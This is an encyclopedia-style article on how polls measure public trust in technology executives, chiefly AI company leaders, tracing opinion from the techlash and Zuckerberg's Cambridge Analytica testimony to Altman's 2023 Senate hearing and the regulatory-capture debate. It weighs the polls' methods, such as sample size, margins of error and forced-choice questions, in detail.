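# Public trust in technology leaders and the reception of what they say about AI

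## What trust in a technology leader means and how polls measure it

Public trust in technology leaders is the willingness of ordinary people to rely on the executives who run the large computing companies. In the 2020s it mostly concerns artificial intelligence (AI) and a few men. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes a rival chatbot, Claude. Elon Musk heads the rocket company SpaceX and founded the AI developer xAI. Mark Zuckerberg leads Meta, Sundar Pichai leads Google, and Satya Nadella leads Microsoft. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI systems run on. In essays, interviews and testimony to legislatures, these executives make very large claims about AI, such as that it will cure diseases, end whole categories of jobs or escape human control.

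Listeners can check little of what technology leaders say about AI. An outsider cannot examine an unreleased AI model or sit in the meeting where a company decides whether to release it. How much weight people give to a claim therefore depends a good deal on what they think of the person making it. Pollsters, most of them American, have tried to measure that opinion. Their results can look contradictory because they asked different questions of different groups of people.

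### Ability, goodwill and honesty

To trust someone is to rely on them without being able to check what they do. The usual account of why people do this goes back to a 1995 model by the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (Lai, Ran and colleagues, 2026) summarises the three beliefs behind trust: that the other party is capable, has the truster's interests at heart, and keeps to principles the truster can accept. These can be called ability, goodwill and honesty, though honesty here means somewhat more than not telling lies.

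A person can rate the same leader very differently on ability, goodwill and honesty. Suppose a bookkeeper thinks the head of an AI company is very good at his job, because his chatbot works, each version improves on the last, and his technical promises come true more or less on time. She also thinks he would put her whole trade out of work without remorse, and she has noticed that he talks about danger to senators and about growth to investors. She might give him nine out of ten on ability and three on goodwill and honesty. She will let the chatbot draft her letters, but she won't take his word that the next model is safe. If anything, her high opinion of his ability makes her more uneasy, since a capable person with bad aims can do more damage than an incompetent one.

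Respondents may not separate these judgements so neatly. Lai and colleagues drafted 14 questions about trust in generative AI (software that produces text or images) to cover five separate grounds for trusting it. The answers of 934 people in China fell into three groups instead of five, and people who scored high on one group tended to score high on the others. The study measured trust in software, but judgements of chief executives seem likely to overlap in a similar way, since someone who dislikes a leader may rate him poorly on everything. The polls of named leaders described below ask one question per leader, so they cannot show which of the three judgements most influences the answers.

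### Trust, confidence and favourability

Pollsters use trust questions to find out whether respondents would rely on somebody, either in general or for a stated purpose. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026) uses the general form and treats the leaders as a group. Confidence questions name the conduct at issue and offer degrees of confidence, usually four. In practice, the two types overlap. For example, YouGov (2026) used the word "trust" with a confidence-style scale in a survey of 1,099 American adults in spring 2026. When asked how much they trusted AI to make ethical decisions, 5 percent answered a great deal, 18 percent a fair amount, 28 percent not much and 36 percent not at all, while 13 percent were not sure.

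Favourability is a looser idea than trust, because people can like someone without relying on them. Someone can enjoy Musk's rocket launches and still not want him to decide how much risk an AI system may carry. People also need to have heard of someone before they can like them, so YouGov's *Sam Altman fame & popularity tracker* reports "fame", the share of people who have heard of Altman, separately from "popularity", which is based on how much they like or dislike him. Many polls report only the second kind of measure, often as net favourability, which is the favourable share minus the unfavourable share.

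What respondents are asked to trust also matters. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) has one question on how much people trust AI and another on whom they trust to use it responsibly. On the second, net trust (those who trusted minus those who did not) was −14 for AI companies and −18 for large technology companies, but these scores rate companies rather than individual people.

Using a product is different again. As Lai and colleagues point out, people use software because it is convenient, because an employer requires it or because they have no alternative. And believing a statement is not the same as trusting the speaker. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) found that Musk's warnings about the dangers of AI struck home with many respondents, while a majority did not trust him to manage the risk. (Experimenters can pull the two apart by showing some people a statement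 with the speaker's name and others the same statement without it.)

### The CNBC and Generation Lab survey of August 2026

In August 2026 the business news channel CNBC and Generation Lab, a polling firm that specialises in young people, published a survey that rated nine leaders by name. According to TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI*, 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 took part. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) gives the question as "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?"

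The trust shares in the table come from TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026). The exact "don't trust" shares come from Wilkins. The rounded ones, along with Nadella's, come from TechRadar.

| Leader | Company | Trust (%) | Don't trust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | 35 | 65 |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | 31 | 69 |
| Elon Musk | SpaceX | 30 | 70 |
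| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | 29 | 71 |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | between 26 and 29 | about 70 |
| Sundar Pichai | Google | 26 | about 75 |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | 24 | about 75 |
| Peter Thiel | Palantir (chairman) | 21 | 79 |
| Alex Karp | Palantir (chief executive) | 19 | 81 |

Palantir, the company at the bottom of the list, sells data-analysis and AI systems to armies and government agencies, including American immigration authorities.

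Press accounts differ on how many respondents distrust Altman. Gizmodo's *Tech CEOs Overwhelmingly Distrusted by Young* reports "about 75%", which would drop him from second place into a tie for fifth. That figure is probably a mistake, because TechSpot's 31 percent trust and Wilkins's 69 percent distrust add up to 100, and TechRadar also puts his distrust at about 70 percent.

The question is about conduct in one domain. "Act responsibly" mainly concerns goodwill and honesty, and ability only slightly, so the bookkeeper in the example would answer "don't trust" without hesitation. Respondents must also decide for themselves what counts as responsible conduct. One may think of model safety, another of layoffs, and another of the data centre being built outside town.

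The answer is also a weak guide to behaviour. Generation Lab ran a separate poll of the same age group at about the same time, and Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) reports that 61 percent of respondents had used ChatGPT in the past month. If both samples describe the same population, at least 30 percent of young Americans both used Altman's product and did not trust him to act responsibly, because the 61 percent who used it and the 69 percent who did not trust him must overlap by at least that much. Cyrus Beschloss, who runs Generation Lab, told Axios that this age group is "kind of thumbs-down on everything", from the president to both political parties. Some of the distrust of executives may be part of that general mood.

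### How precise the scores are

Any sample misses the true figure by some amount, even if nothing goes wrong. With random selection, the typical size of the miss (the standard error) is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share of people giving an answer and n the number of respondents. The product p(1 − p) is largest when opinion splits evenly, at 0.25, and pollsters generally use this worst case so that one margin covers every question. Multiplying by 1.96 widens the range until it would catch the true figure in 95 samples out of 100:

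1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,088) = 0.0297, or 2.97 percentage points.

For shares near 30 percent, the margin is slightly smaller, about 2.7 points. That puts Zuckerberg's true figure anywhere from about 26 to 32 percent, Musk's from 27 to 33 and Altman's from 28 to 34, so the three ranges largely overlap.

Because the same people rated all three men, whether a gap between two of them is statistically significant depends on how many respondents trusted one and not the other. If very few did, even a small gap could be significant. For Altman's two-point lead over Zuckerberg to pass the usual 95 percent test, no more than about 11 percent of the sample could have trusted only one of them. The press accounts do not give that number, and 11 percent would be remarkably low for two such different men, so nobody can rank Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg from the published figures. The gap between Nadella's 35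 percent and Karp's 19 is far outside sampling error, and so is Altman's seven-point lead over Amodei, although it is less clear what that lead measures.

All of this assumes random selection, which Generation Lab does not use. According to the firm's *Frequently Asked Questions*, people join its panel by signing up after seeing an advertisement, and they earn up to $5 or more for each survey they complete by email or text message. The firm calls the panel nationally representative, which in practice means that it resembles the population on characteristics such as age or region. It still reports ordinary margins of error. *Youth & Current Affairs in the USA* (Gates, 2024), an earlier report by the firm for CNBC, gives 3.1 points for 1,033 respondents, which matches the formula for a random sample to within rounding. The August survey probably drew on the same panel. If so, its margin of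 2.97 points is a minimum, because it leaves out any differences between people who answer paid surveys and people who do not.

It is hard to say how much that adds. Pew Research Center (2026) warns that bogus respondents, people who answer carelessly or falsely, mainly threaten online polls open to volunteers, and that panels recruited offline by random selection (probability panels) are generally immune. The errors may not cancel out, because Pew found that such respondents tend to say they voted for whoever won. *Younger Americans Share Similar Issue Attitudes By Survey Mode* (Bennett, 2024) is more reassuring. It compared 4,000 Americans under 35 whom pollsters had reached by phone, text message, online panel and social media. Their views on issues were similar across methods, but their party loyalties and voting intentions differed. Volunteer recruitment might therefore not distort answers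 about data centres much. It is more likely to distort ratings of Musk or Thiel, because both have taken sides in party politics.

### What forced choice does to an unfamiliar name

Trust and distrust add up to 100 percent wherever press accounts give exact figures for both, so respondents apparently could not answer "don't know". Survey researchers call this a forced choice, and it matters most for people few respondents recognized.

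Many people may choose "not sure" when a poll offers it. In February 2026, Generation Lab (2026) asked 954 Democrats and independents about possible presidential candidates and included "not sure" among the answers. Twenty percent chose it for Kamala Harris, the former vice president, and 79 percent chose it for Ruben Gallego, a senator from Arizona.

Thiel is the clearest case among the technology leaders. He co-founded Palantir and invests in technology companies, and he appears in public less than most of the others on the list. In the Generation Lab poll, 79 percent of respondents did not trust him. Yet Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) reports a national survey from June 2026 in which 8 percent viewed him favourably, 23 percent viewed him unfavourably and 69 percent had no opinion. However, *What Americans Think About VP Vance* (Boudreau, 2026)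 describes Navigator's survey of that month as one of 1,000 registered voters of all ages, from a different volunteer panel, whereas nobody in the Generation Lab sample was over 34. Navigator also asked about favourability rather than responsible conduct. Even so, it seems unlikely that all the young adults who said they did not trust Thiel had a considered view of him.

Net favourability has the opposite defect. In Navigator's surveys, spread over 2025 and 2026, Thiel scores −14, against −20 for Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, −21 for Zuckerberg and −25 for Musk. He is the least disliked of the four by that measure, but the second least trusted of nine by Generation Lab's. His obscurity contributes to both results, because people without an opinion are left out of Navigator's net score but have to pick a side in Generation Lab's survey.

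A Verasight survey allows the same comparison for four more leaders. In April 2026 the polling company asked 2,000 American adults how favourably they saw various technology executives, and offered both a neutral answer and "not familiar with this person". It reported the results for the four men in *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026), *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026), *Many Americans don't know who Jensen Huang is* (2026) and *Americans have a negative view of Elon Musk* (2026).

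| Leader | Not familiar (%) | Neutral (%) | Favourable (%) | Unfavourable (%) | Young adults who "don't trust" him, Generation Lab (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 2 | 16 | 34 | 47 | 70 |
| Altman | 31 | 24 | 18 | 28 | 69 |
| Huang | 45 | 25 | 18 | 12 | about 70 |
| Amodei | 50 | 24 | 12 | 13 | about 75 |

More Americans liked Huang than disliked him, yet about 70 percent of the young adults who answered the forced-choice question did not trust him. Musk is a useful baseline because practically everyone knows who he is. His distrust figure is 23 points higher than his unfavourable figure, and unfamiliarity can explain almost none of that gap. It must come from the younger sample, the more demanding question and people with neutral feelings. The gap grows as familiarity falls, to 41 points for Altman, about 58 for Huang and about 62 for Amodei. Four leaders are not many, but we would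 expect this pattern if a large share of the people who had never heard of a leader chose "don't trust".

People without a firm opinion do not always answer negatively. Napolitan News Service's *Survey Of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026) asked about Musk in June and offered "not sure" and "never heard of him" as answers, but no neutral option. In that survey, 42 percent viewed him favourably and 48 percent unfavourably. Compared with Verasight's figures from April, the unfavourable share is almost the same and the favourable share is eight points higher. The comparison is only suggestive, because Napolitan polled registered voters and Verasight polled all adults. Perhaps people are more willing to give someone the benefit of the doubt when asked a vague question about liking than when asked about responsibility.

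Someone who has never heard of Thiel can still truthfully answer "don't trust", because they aren't willing to rely on him. About one in five is a reasonable estimate of how many young people would take Thiel's word on AI. But it is a mistake to read the other four in five as hostile, as Wilkins's headline does with the word "hate". A forced choice counts people who withhold trust from a stranger together with people who actively distrust a man they know about. Active distrust ought to be much harder for a good speech or a frank interview to change.

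### How many people know the companies

Surveys also find that recognition of company names is uneven. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey that asked 2,187 registered voters on YouGov's online panel which companies they had heard of. Ten of the companies were real, and one, Moros, was invented to check for careless answers. Only 1.8 percent said they had heard of Moros.

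At least 92 percent had heard of each of the older giants: Google, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Meta. For OpenAI the figure was 74 percent, for Nvidia 54, for Anthropic 47, for the Chinese developer DeepSeek 42 and for xAI 15. Some products are much better known than their makers. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 90 percent of adults had heard of ChatGPT, and 51 percent had heard of Grok, xAI's chatbot. Alvarez and colleagues did not ask what people knew about the companies, so a voter who has seen the name Anthropic in one headline counts the same as one who uses Claude every day.

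Voters aged 18 to 30 were more likely than those over 65 to have heard of the AI companies, by 13 points for OpenAI and 29 for DeepSeek, though they were less likely to know the older large technology companies. National figures on unfamiliarity therefore probably overstate how many of Generation Lab's young respondents were guessing about Altman or Amodei. Some probably still were, since Verasight found that only 59 percent of adults under 30 had heard of Claude.

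Recognition also varies with sex, education and party. Men were 25.5 points more likely than women to have heard of Nvidia. People with postgraduate degrees were 26 points more likely to know Anthropic than people who had not gone past high school, and Democrats were 20 points more likely to know it than Republicans. So when Democrats and Republicans rate Anthropic or its chief executive differently, part of the gap may come from who has heard of them, and a poll without a "don't know" option will record that as a difference in trust.

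## From admired founders to warnings before Congress, up to 2023

In the 2000s and early 2010s, the founders of American technology companies were among the country's most admired business people. *Time* magazine named Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg its Person of the Year in 2010, when he was 26. Some of that admiration lasted into the company's scandals. At a House hearing in April 2018, the Republican chairman, Greg Walden, called Zuckerberg "one of the era's greatest entrepreneurs" but wondered whether Facebook had "moved too fast and broken too many things" (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Facebook*, 2018, hearing transcript).

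Five years later, Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee and asked the government to license his own industry. By then, public opinion of technology companies had fallen a long way. Most of the polls that trace this decline predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The polls covered companies and industries, because pollsters seldom asked about founders by name.

### The techlash in the polls

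In the late 2010s, public opinion turned against large technology companies, a shift journalists called the "techlash". Pew Research Center's *Americans much less positive about tech companies’ impact on U.S.* found that the share of Americans who thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country fell from 71 percent in 2015 to 50 percent in July 2019, while the share who saw a negative effect rose from 17 to 33 percent. Americans' views of other institutions worsened too. Positive ratings of churches and religious organisations, for example, fell from 59 to 52 percent in two years (Pew Research Center, 2019), though ratings of technology companies started higher and fell faster.

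The polling company Gallup has asked Americans about roughly two dozen industries every year since 2001. *Techlash?*, by Gallup and the Knight Foundation, gives the figures for the internet industry up to 2019, and Gallup (2021) continues the series.

| What respondents rated | Positive at first (%) | Positive later (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Technology companies' effect on the country (Pew Research Center) | 71 (2015) | 50 (2019) |
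| The internet industry (Gallup) | 60 (2015) | 43 (2019), 49 (2020), 35 (2021) |
| Companies "such as Amazon, Facebook and Google" (Gallup) | 46 (August 2019) | 34 (early 2021) |
| The computer industry (Gallup) | 56 or more (every year from 2001 to 2020) | 51 (2021) |

Public opinion of the computer industry held up much better than opinion of the internet industry, so people seem to have blamed companies that run websites more than those that make machines. They still valued technology itself. Mercatus Center's *Amidst "Techlash," Many Americans Still View Technology Industry in a Positive Light* cites a late 2017 Pew poll in which 42 percent named technology as what had most improved American life in the past 50 years. That was the top answer, with three times the share for medicine and health.

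Gallup attributed the decline mainly to politics. Democrats' views of the information industries worsened in 2018 and Republicans' in 2021. Pew Research Center had found similar declines in both parties up to 2019, with Democrats ten points more positive. In January 2021, Twitter and Facebook banned Donald Trump after the attack on the Capitol. Poynter (2021) reports that between August 2019 and February 2021, the share of people with a negative view of the big technology companies rose from 37 to 65 percent among Republicans and from 33 to 44 percent among independents.

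Republicans and Democrats were angry about different things. Many Republicans thought the companies censored conservatives. In the Gallup and Knight Foundation survey, 80 percent of Democrats were very concerned about foreign interference in elections online, compared with 23 percent of Republicans. But they agreed that companies like Facebook, Google, Amazon and Apple had too much power, a view held by 77 percent of all respondents.

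Brookings' *How Americans' confidence in technology firms has dropped* draws on surveys of the same 2,370 people in the summer of 2018 and again in 2021, which help show when trust fell. In 2018, well into the techlash, Amazon was still the second most trusted of the institutions listed and Google the fourth, while Facebook was already third from the bottom. By 2021 Amazon and Google had fallen to the middle. All three companies lost between 13 and 18 percent of their average score on a scale from 1 to 4, more than any other institution, although the researchers had expected the pandemic to make people grateful for deliveries and information. Confidence fell in every group they examined, most of all among the 47 panel members who identified as neither male nor female. Among age groups, it fell fastest in the youngest fifth. The low marks that young Americans gave AI executives in 2026 therefore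 continue a decline that began before ChatGPT was released.

Distrust of technology companies did not lead to steadily growing support for regulation. According to Gallup, the share of Americans who wanted more regulation of these companies rose from 48 percent in August 2019 to 57 percent in early 2021. But Pew Research Center's *Support for more regulation of tech companies has declined in U.S.* shows it falling from 56 percent in April 2021 to 44 percent about a year later. Among conservative Republicans, it fell from 59 to 35 percent. They still disliked the companies, but they may have become less willing to let a Democratic administration write the rules.

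### Cambridge Analytica and fourteen years of apologies

The Cambridge Analytica scandal, the one most people associate with the techlash, broke in March 2018. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, had run a Facebook app that gathered data on the people who installed it and all their friends, up to 87 million people altogether. He passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked for Trump's 2016 campaign. Facebook learned of this in 2015, asked for the data to be deleted and accepted assurances that it had been.

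Zuckerberg testified for two days in April 2018. "It was my mistake, and I am sorry," he told the House committee. He said Facebook had believed developers who promised not to sell data, but now knew that "we cannot just take the developers' word for it". Several members of Congress were no longer willing to take his word. Jan Schakowsky, a Democrat from Illinois, read out a series of his apologies, starting with one from his student days in 2003, and told him that self-regulation "simply does not work". Her colleague Frank Pallone described a cycle in which reporters expose a company, the company apologises, Congress holds a hearing and nothing happens.

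The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci had published a similar list in *Wired* a few days earlier, in *Why Zuckerberg’s 14-Year Apology Tour Hasn’t Fixed Facebook* (Tufekci, 2018). In 2006 Zuckerberg apologised for News Feed, which gathered everyone's activity on one page without warning, and in 2007 for Beacon, an advertising system that made people's purchases public. In 2010 he promised simpler privacy controls "in the coming weeks". Tufekci points out that eight years later the company answered the Cambridge Analytica scandal by announcing that its privacy tools would become easier to find. She thought the apologies would keep coming because nobody could overrule Zuckerberg, who controlled the company's voting shares.

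Zuckerberg told the House that Facebook was "an idealistic and optimistic company" and had already changed its systems in 2014 in ways that would stop an app like Kogan's. He called the sale of the data a breach of people's trust, but he did not think it broke the company's 2011 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. He noted that outside audits had found no material problems. But after an investigation prompted by the scandal, the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 for violating the agency's privacy order.

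Each of Zuckerberg's apologies conceded a lapse of ability and asked the public to keep believing in his goodwill. That can work once or twice, but by 2018 he had promised to do better so many times that the problem was honesty. His composure reassured investors even while lawmakers scoffed, according to TechCentral's *Zuckerberg survives unruffled after two days of testimony* (2018). He was still apologising in January 2024, when he turned round at a Senate hearing to face the parents of children harmed through social media. Newsday (2024) called the scene "a time-worn convention".

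### Whom Americans trusted to build AI in 2018

Two months after Zuckerberg's testimony, the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked Americans which organisations they trusted with AI. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) describes the survey, which YouGov ran with 2,000 adults from 6 to 14 June 2018. Respondents were asked how much confidence they had in each organisation "to develop AI in the best interests of the public", and could answer "I don't know". Each person rated five organisations picked at random from a list of 15, so each organisation received only 600 to 750 ratings. The percentages below come from the full tables of the Center for the Governance of AI (2019), the Oxford research centre where Zhang and Dafoe worked. "Confident" combines "a great deal" and "a fair amount".

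| Organisation | Confident (%) | No confidence (%) | Don't know (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University researchers | 50 | 13 | 15 |
| "Tech companies" in general | 44 | 15 | 12 |
| Microsoft | 44 | 18 | 11 |
| Amazon | 40 | 22 | 12 |
| A non-profit such as OpenAI | 40 | 14 | 23 |
| Google | 39 | 22 | 13 |
| Apple | 37 | 22 | 14 |
| Facebook | 19 | 41 | 13 |

Each company received so few ratings that the margin of error is about four points either way, so the differences between Amazon, OpenAI and Google are too small to rank them. Facebook, however, is clearly last. The Cambridge Analytica scandal cannot fully explain this, because Zhang and Dafoe had run a pilot study in July 2017, eight months before the scandal broke, and respondents already had much less confidence in Facebook than in the others.

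In 2018 OpenAI was a small research laboratory that few people had heard of, and almost a quarter of respondents chose "I don't know" when asked about it. Among those who gave an opinion, 52 percent were confident in OpenAI, about the same as the 49 percent for Microsoft. But respondents who moved the mouse over the name could read that OpenAI was a non-profit that "seeks to develop safe AI", so many were probably rating that description. In March 2019 OpenAI announced that it would set up a profit-making arm to attract investors.

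Zhang and Dafoe also asked whether respondents supported developing AI, and tested whether trust in companies predicted the answer. On a scale from −2 to 2, the estimated effect was −0.02 with a standard error of 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. Earlier research on genetically modified food and nanotechnology had found that people who distrusted the industry tended to oppose its products. Zhang and Dafoe had not planned this test in advance, and AI was a remote subject for most people in 2018. Still, Americans at that time could distrust the companies without opposing the development of AI.

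### Going direct

By 2008 Zuckerberg had written four posts on Facebook's blog, and by Tufekci's count every one apologized for or explained something that had upset users. In 2018 he gave interviews about Cambridge Analytica to CNN, *The New York Times* and several other outlets, but not to the *Guardian* and *Observer* reporters who broke the story. Around 2020, other technology executives began to recommend a more thorough version of this approach, called "going direct". An executive who goes direct publishes an essay or a series of posts, or talks for two or three hours to a friendly podcast host, and leaves reporters to quote from the result.

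Musk's car company Tesla reportedly dissolved its American press office in 2020. In 2021 Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, announced that his company would publish its own "fact checks" of news coverage, and he encouraged other companies to become publishers too. That year the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched an online magazine about technology, *Future*, which it closed in 2022.

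Executives wrote essays mainly to control how their views were presented. A reporter can quote only the one careless sentence from an hour's conversation, and after 2016 many founders were convinced that the press had made up its mind about them. An essay reaches employees, investors and possible recruits in the author's own words. Readers also benefit, because they can follow the whole argument and hold the author to it years later.

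When a technology leader publishes an essay, no one can interrupt to question its claims. Tufekci complained that even the journalists of 2018 never asked Zuckerberg what he meant by calling two billion users a "community" when he alone made the decisions. A podcast host who wants the guest to return is even less likely to press such a point, which leaves listeners without an informed person to test the claims for them.

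In February 2023 Altman published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay on OpenAI's website about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people in every area. In March he talked for more than two hours on the podcast of Lex Fridman, a computer scientist known for gentle interviews. In May he took questions from senators.

### Altman before the Senate, May 2023

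Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, opened the hearing on 16 May 2023 by playing a software clone of his voice reading a text written by ChatGPT. The text, reproduced in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), begins with a warning about "what happens when technology outpaces regulation". Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, sat beside Altman.

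Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* quotes Altman telling Blumenthal, "My worst fear is we cause significant harm to the world." He added that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong". When the Republican Josh Hawley asked whether language models could manipulate undecided voters, Altman admitted he was nervous about it. According to CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* (2023), he compared the problem to the arrival of Photoshop, when doctored pictures fooled people until they learned to be wary, and expected it to be "like that on steroids".

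Altman wanted a new federal agency to license the most powerful models, with safety tests before release and independent audits. Star Herald's *ChatGPT chief says artificial intelligence should be regulated* reports that he wanted the agency to block any model that could copy itself and escape onto other computers. He combined these warnings with large promises. In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) wrote of "tremendous possibilities for humanity", and he hoped that AI would one day help to cure cancer, according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*.

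The senators treated him far better than their colleagues had treated Zuckerberg. Dick Durbin of Illinois said he could not remember a large company ever pleading with Congress to regulate it. John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked whether Altman would be qualified to run the new agency. Altman replied that he loved his job and offered to suggest other names. He also told Kennedy that he held no equity in OpenAI. Afterwards Blumenthal told reporters that Altman was "night and day" compared with other chief executives. The evening before, Altman had demonstrated ChatGPT to about 60 members of the House at a dinner that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Mike Johnson, a Republican, had organised.

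Guilt about social media partly explains how senators received Altman. Blumenthal admitted during the hearing that Congress had missed its chance to regulate social media companies and did not want to miss another. Altman also had the advantage of testifying before any scandal, about harms that had not yet happened. When Zuckerberg conceded in 2018 that his industry needed regulation, he was explaining a harm that had already occurred.

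### The statement on extinction risk

Two weeks later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. It declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, all signed it. More than 350 people initially signed, including Bill Gates, Representative Lieu and two of the most cited researchers in the field, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

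The organisers kept the statement short so that people who disagreed about remedies could all sign. As a result, it did not commit the executives to anything. In an earlier open letter, published in March, the Future of Life Institute had asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign that letter, but Musk did, in the same month he registered xAI as a company.

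### Candour or regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules that govern it to its own advantage, and licensing is a classic way to do this. Suppose a licence for a large AI model required a year of tests, an outside audit and a team of lawyers. The cost would be much the same for every applicant. OpenAI, with billions of dollars from Microsoft, could pay it easily, while a start-up might not survive it and volunteers who give their models away could not pay at all. The agency would also need experts, most of whom work for the companies. Kennedy's question to Altman, and Altman's offer to recommend people, show how easily the agency could come to rely on them. At the same hearing, Marcus warned the senators that rules might do little except keep out small players.

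Critics made the charge more forcefully in the autumn. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the AI research team Google Brain and later started a fund that builds AI companies, told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with free, open models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei by name of attempting regulatory capture. Quartz had made the point more mildly in May, calling Altman's request "a smart maneuver" because a company that expects regulation benefits from appearing to welcome it and helping to write it.

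Altman answered that he wanted the rules to apply to OpenAI and its largest rivals, and not to small companies. *Governance of superintelligence*, a post he co-wrote on OpenAI's website in May 2023, proposed exempting all models below a high capability threshold, including open-source projects. Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments. Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google that spring to speak freely about the threat, which did not fit the claim of a big-company conspiracy.

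The executives' earlier writings suggest that they were sincere and had not invented their fears about AI to protect a product. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and the next month he called on governments to regulate it. Amodei co-wrote a well-known paper on AI accidents in 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic.

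Altman was less welcoming of regulation when it took the form of a specific law. A week after the Senate hearing, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might have to leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, the EU's planned law. Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. In June the journalist Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials in 2022 to keep general-purpose systems such as its own out of the law's "high-risk" category, which carried the heaviest duties. OpenAI replied that it had offered its comments at the request of policymakers. This looks more like ordinary lobbying for lighter rules than an attempt at capture by licensing, because a company that wanted high barriers against its rivals would have welcomed a strict law. Even so, the lobbying was hard to reconcile with what Altman had told the Senate.

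The critics also had financial interests. Meta had begun to give away its Llama models, and a licensing agency could have stopped it from doing so. Ng's fund invested in the kind of small company that licensing would burden. Nearly everyone in the argument stood to gain from their own position, so we can't tell who was right by looking at who would profit. Hinton and Bengio are the best evidence that an informed person could hold this fear without owning an AI company, though their example doesn't show that licensing was the right remedy.

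### Andreessen's manifesto

Marc Andreessen was the most combative of the critics. He co-wrote one of the first popular web browsers in the 1990s, co-founded Andreessen Horowitz and sits on Meta's board. In June 2023 he published an essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, which borrows an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle. When American states banned alcohol, Baptists supported the ban because they thought drink was sinful, and bootleggers supported it because it made them rich. In his version, the Baptists are people who sincerely worry about AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if the government protected a small cartel of approved AI companies.

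*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which Andreessen published on his firm's website on 16 October 2023, went further. The roughly 5,000-word essay opens with "We are being lied to." Andreessen argues that technology is the main source of growth, that growth lifts people out of poverty, and that AI can speed up every other technology. He adds that AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and many other causes. He concludes that slowing AI down will cause deaths, and that deaths which AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". He then lists "enemies", which he describes as bad ideas and not bad people, including "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety".

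In May, Altman had told senators that AI might do great harm and that government should step in. Andreessen told his readers that the harm would come from heeding such warnings. His argument depends on AI saving more lives than it takes, which the signers of the extinction statement doubted. Delay can certainly kill people, as it does when a regulator holds up a good medicine for a year. But few people conclude that drug trials are murder, because some medicines turn out to be harmful and nobody knows beforehand which ones.

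Andreessen also published the manifesto directly to readers, with no editor to ask him to answer the obvious objection or mention how much his firm had invested in AI. People who followed the industry in 2023 heard some very rich men warn that AI might end the world, while Andreessen, also very rich, called the warning a lie.

### Did the public want companies to regulate themselves?

The first American arrangement for AI safety was voluntary. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised the White House they would test their models before release and let outsiders look for flaws. In September Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate majority leader, invited Altman, Musk, Zuckerberg and other executives to a closed meeting with senators. He asked who thought the government should have a role in regulating AI, and every guest raised a hand. By the end of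 the year, Congress had still not created a licensing agency.

Most Americans did not want to leave the regulation of AI to technology companies. Concern about AI had risen sharply since 2022. In July 2023, YouGov surveyed about 1,000 voters for the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for stricter rules. Eighty-two percent did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. Fifty-six percent supported a federal agency for AI, and 14 percent opposed one. An advocacy group chooses its questions with its goals in mind, but pollsters with less at stake found similar attitudes. In a 2023 survey by Gallup and Bentley University, only 21 percent of Americans trusted businesses at least "some" to use AI responsibly.

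Pew surveyed about 5,000 adults on data privacy in the week of Altman's testimony. Among those who had heard of AI, 70 percent had little or no trust in companies to make responsible decisions about using it in their products. Similarly, 77 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of social media companies to admit mistakes publicly and take responsibility for misusing data, although Zuckerberg, the best known of those leaders, had been publicly admitting mistakes since 2003.

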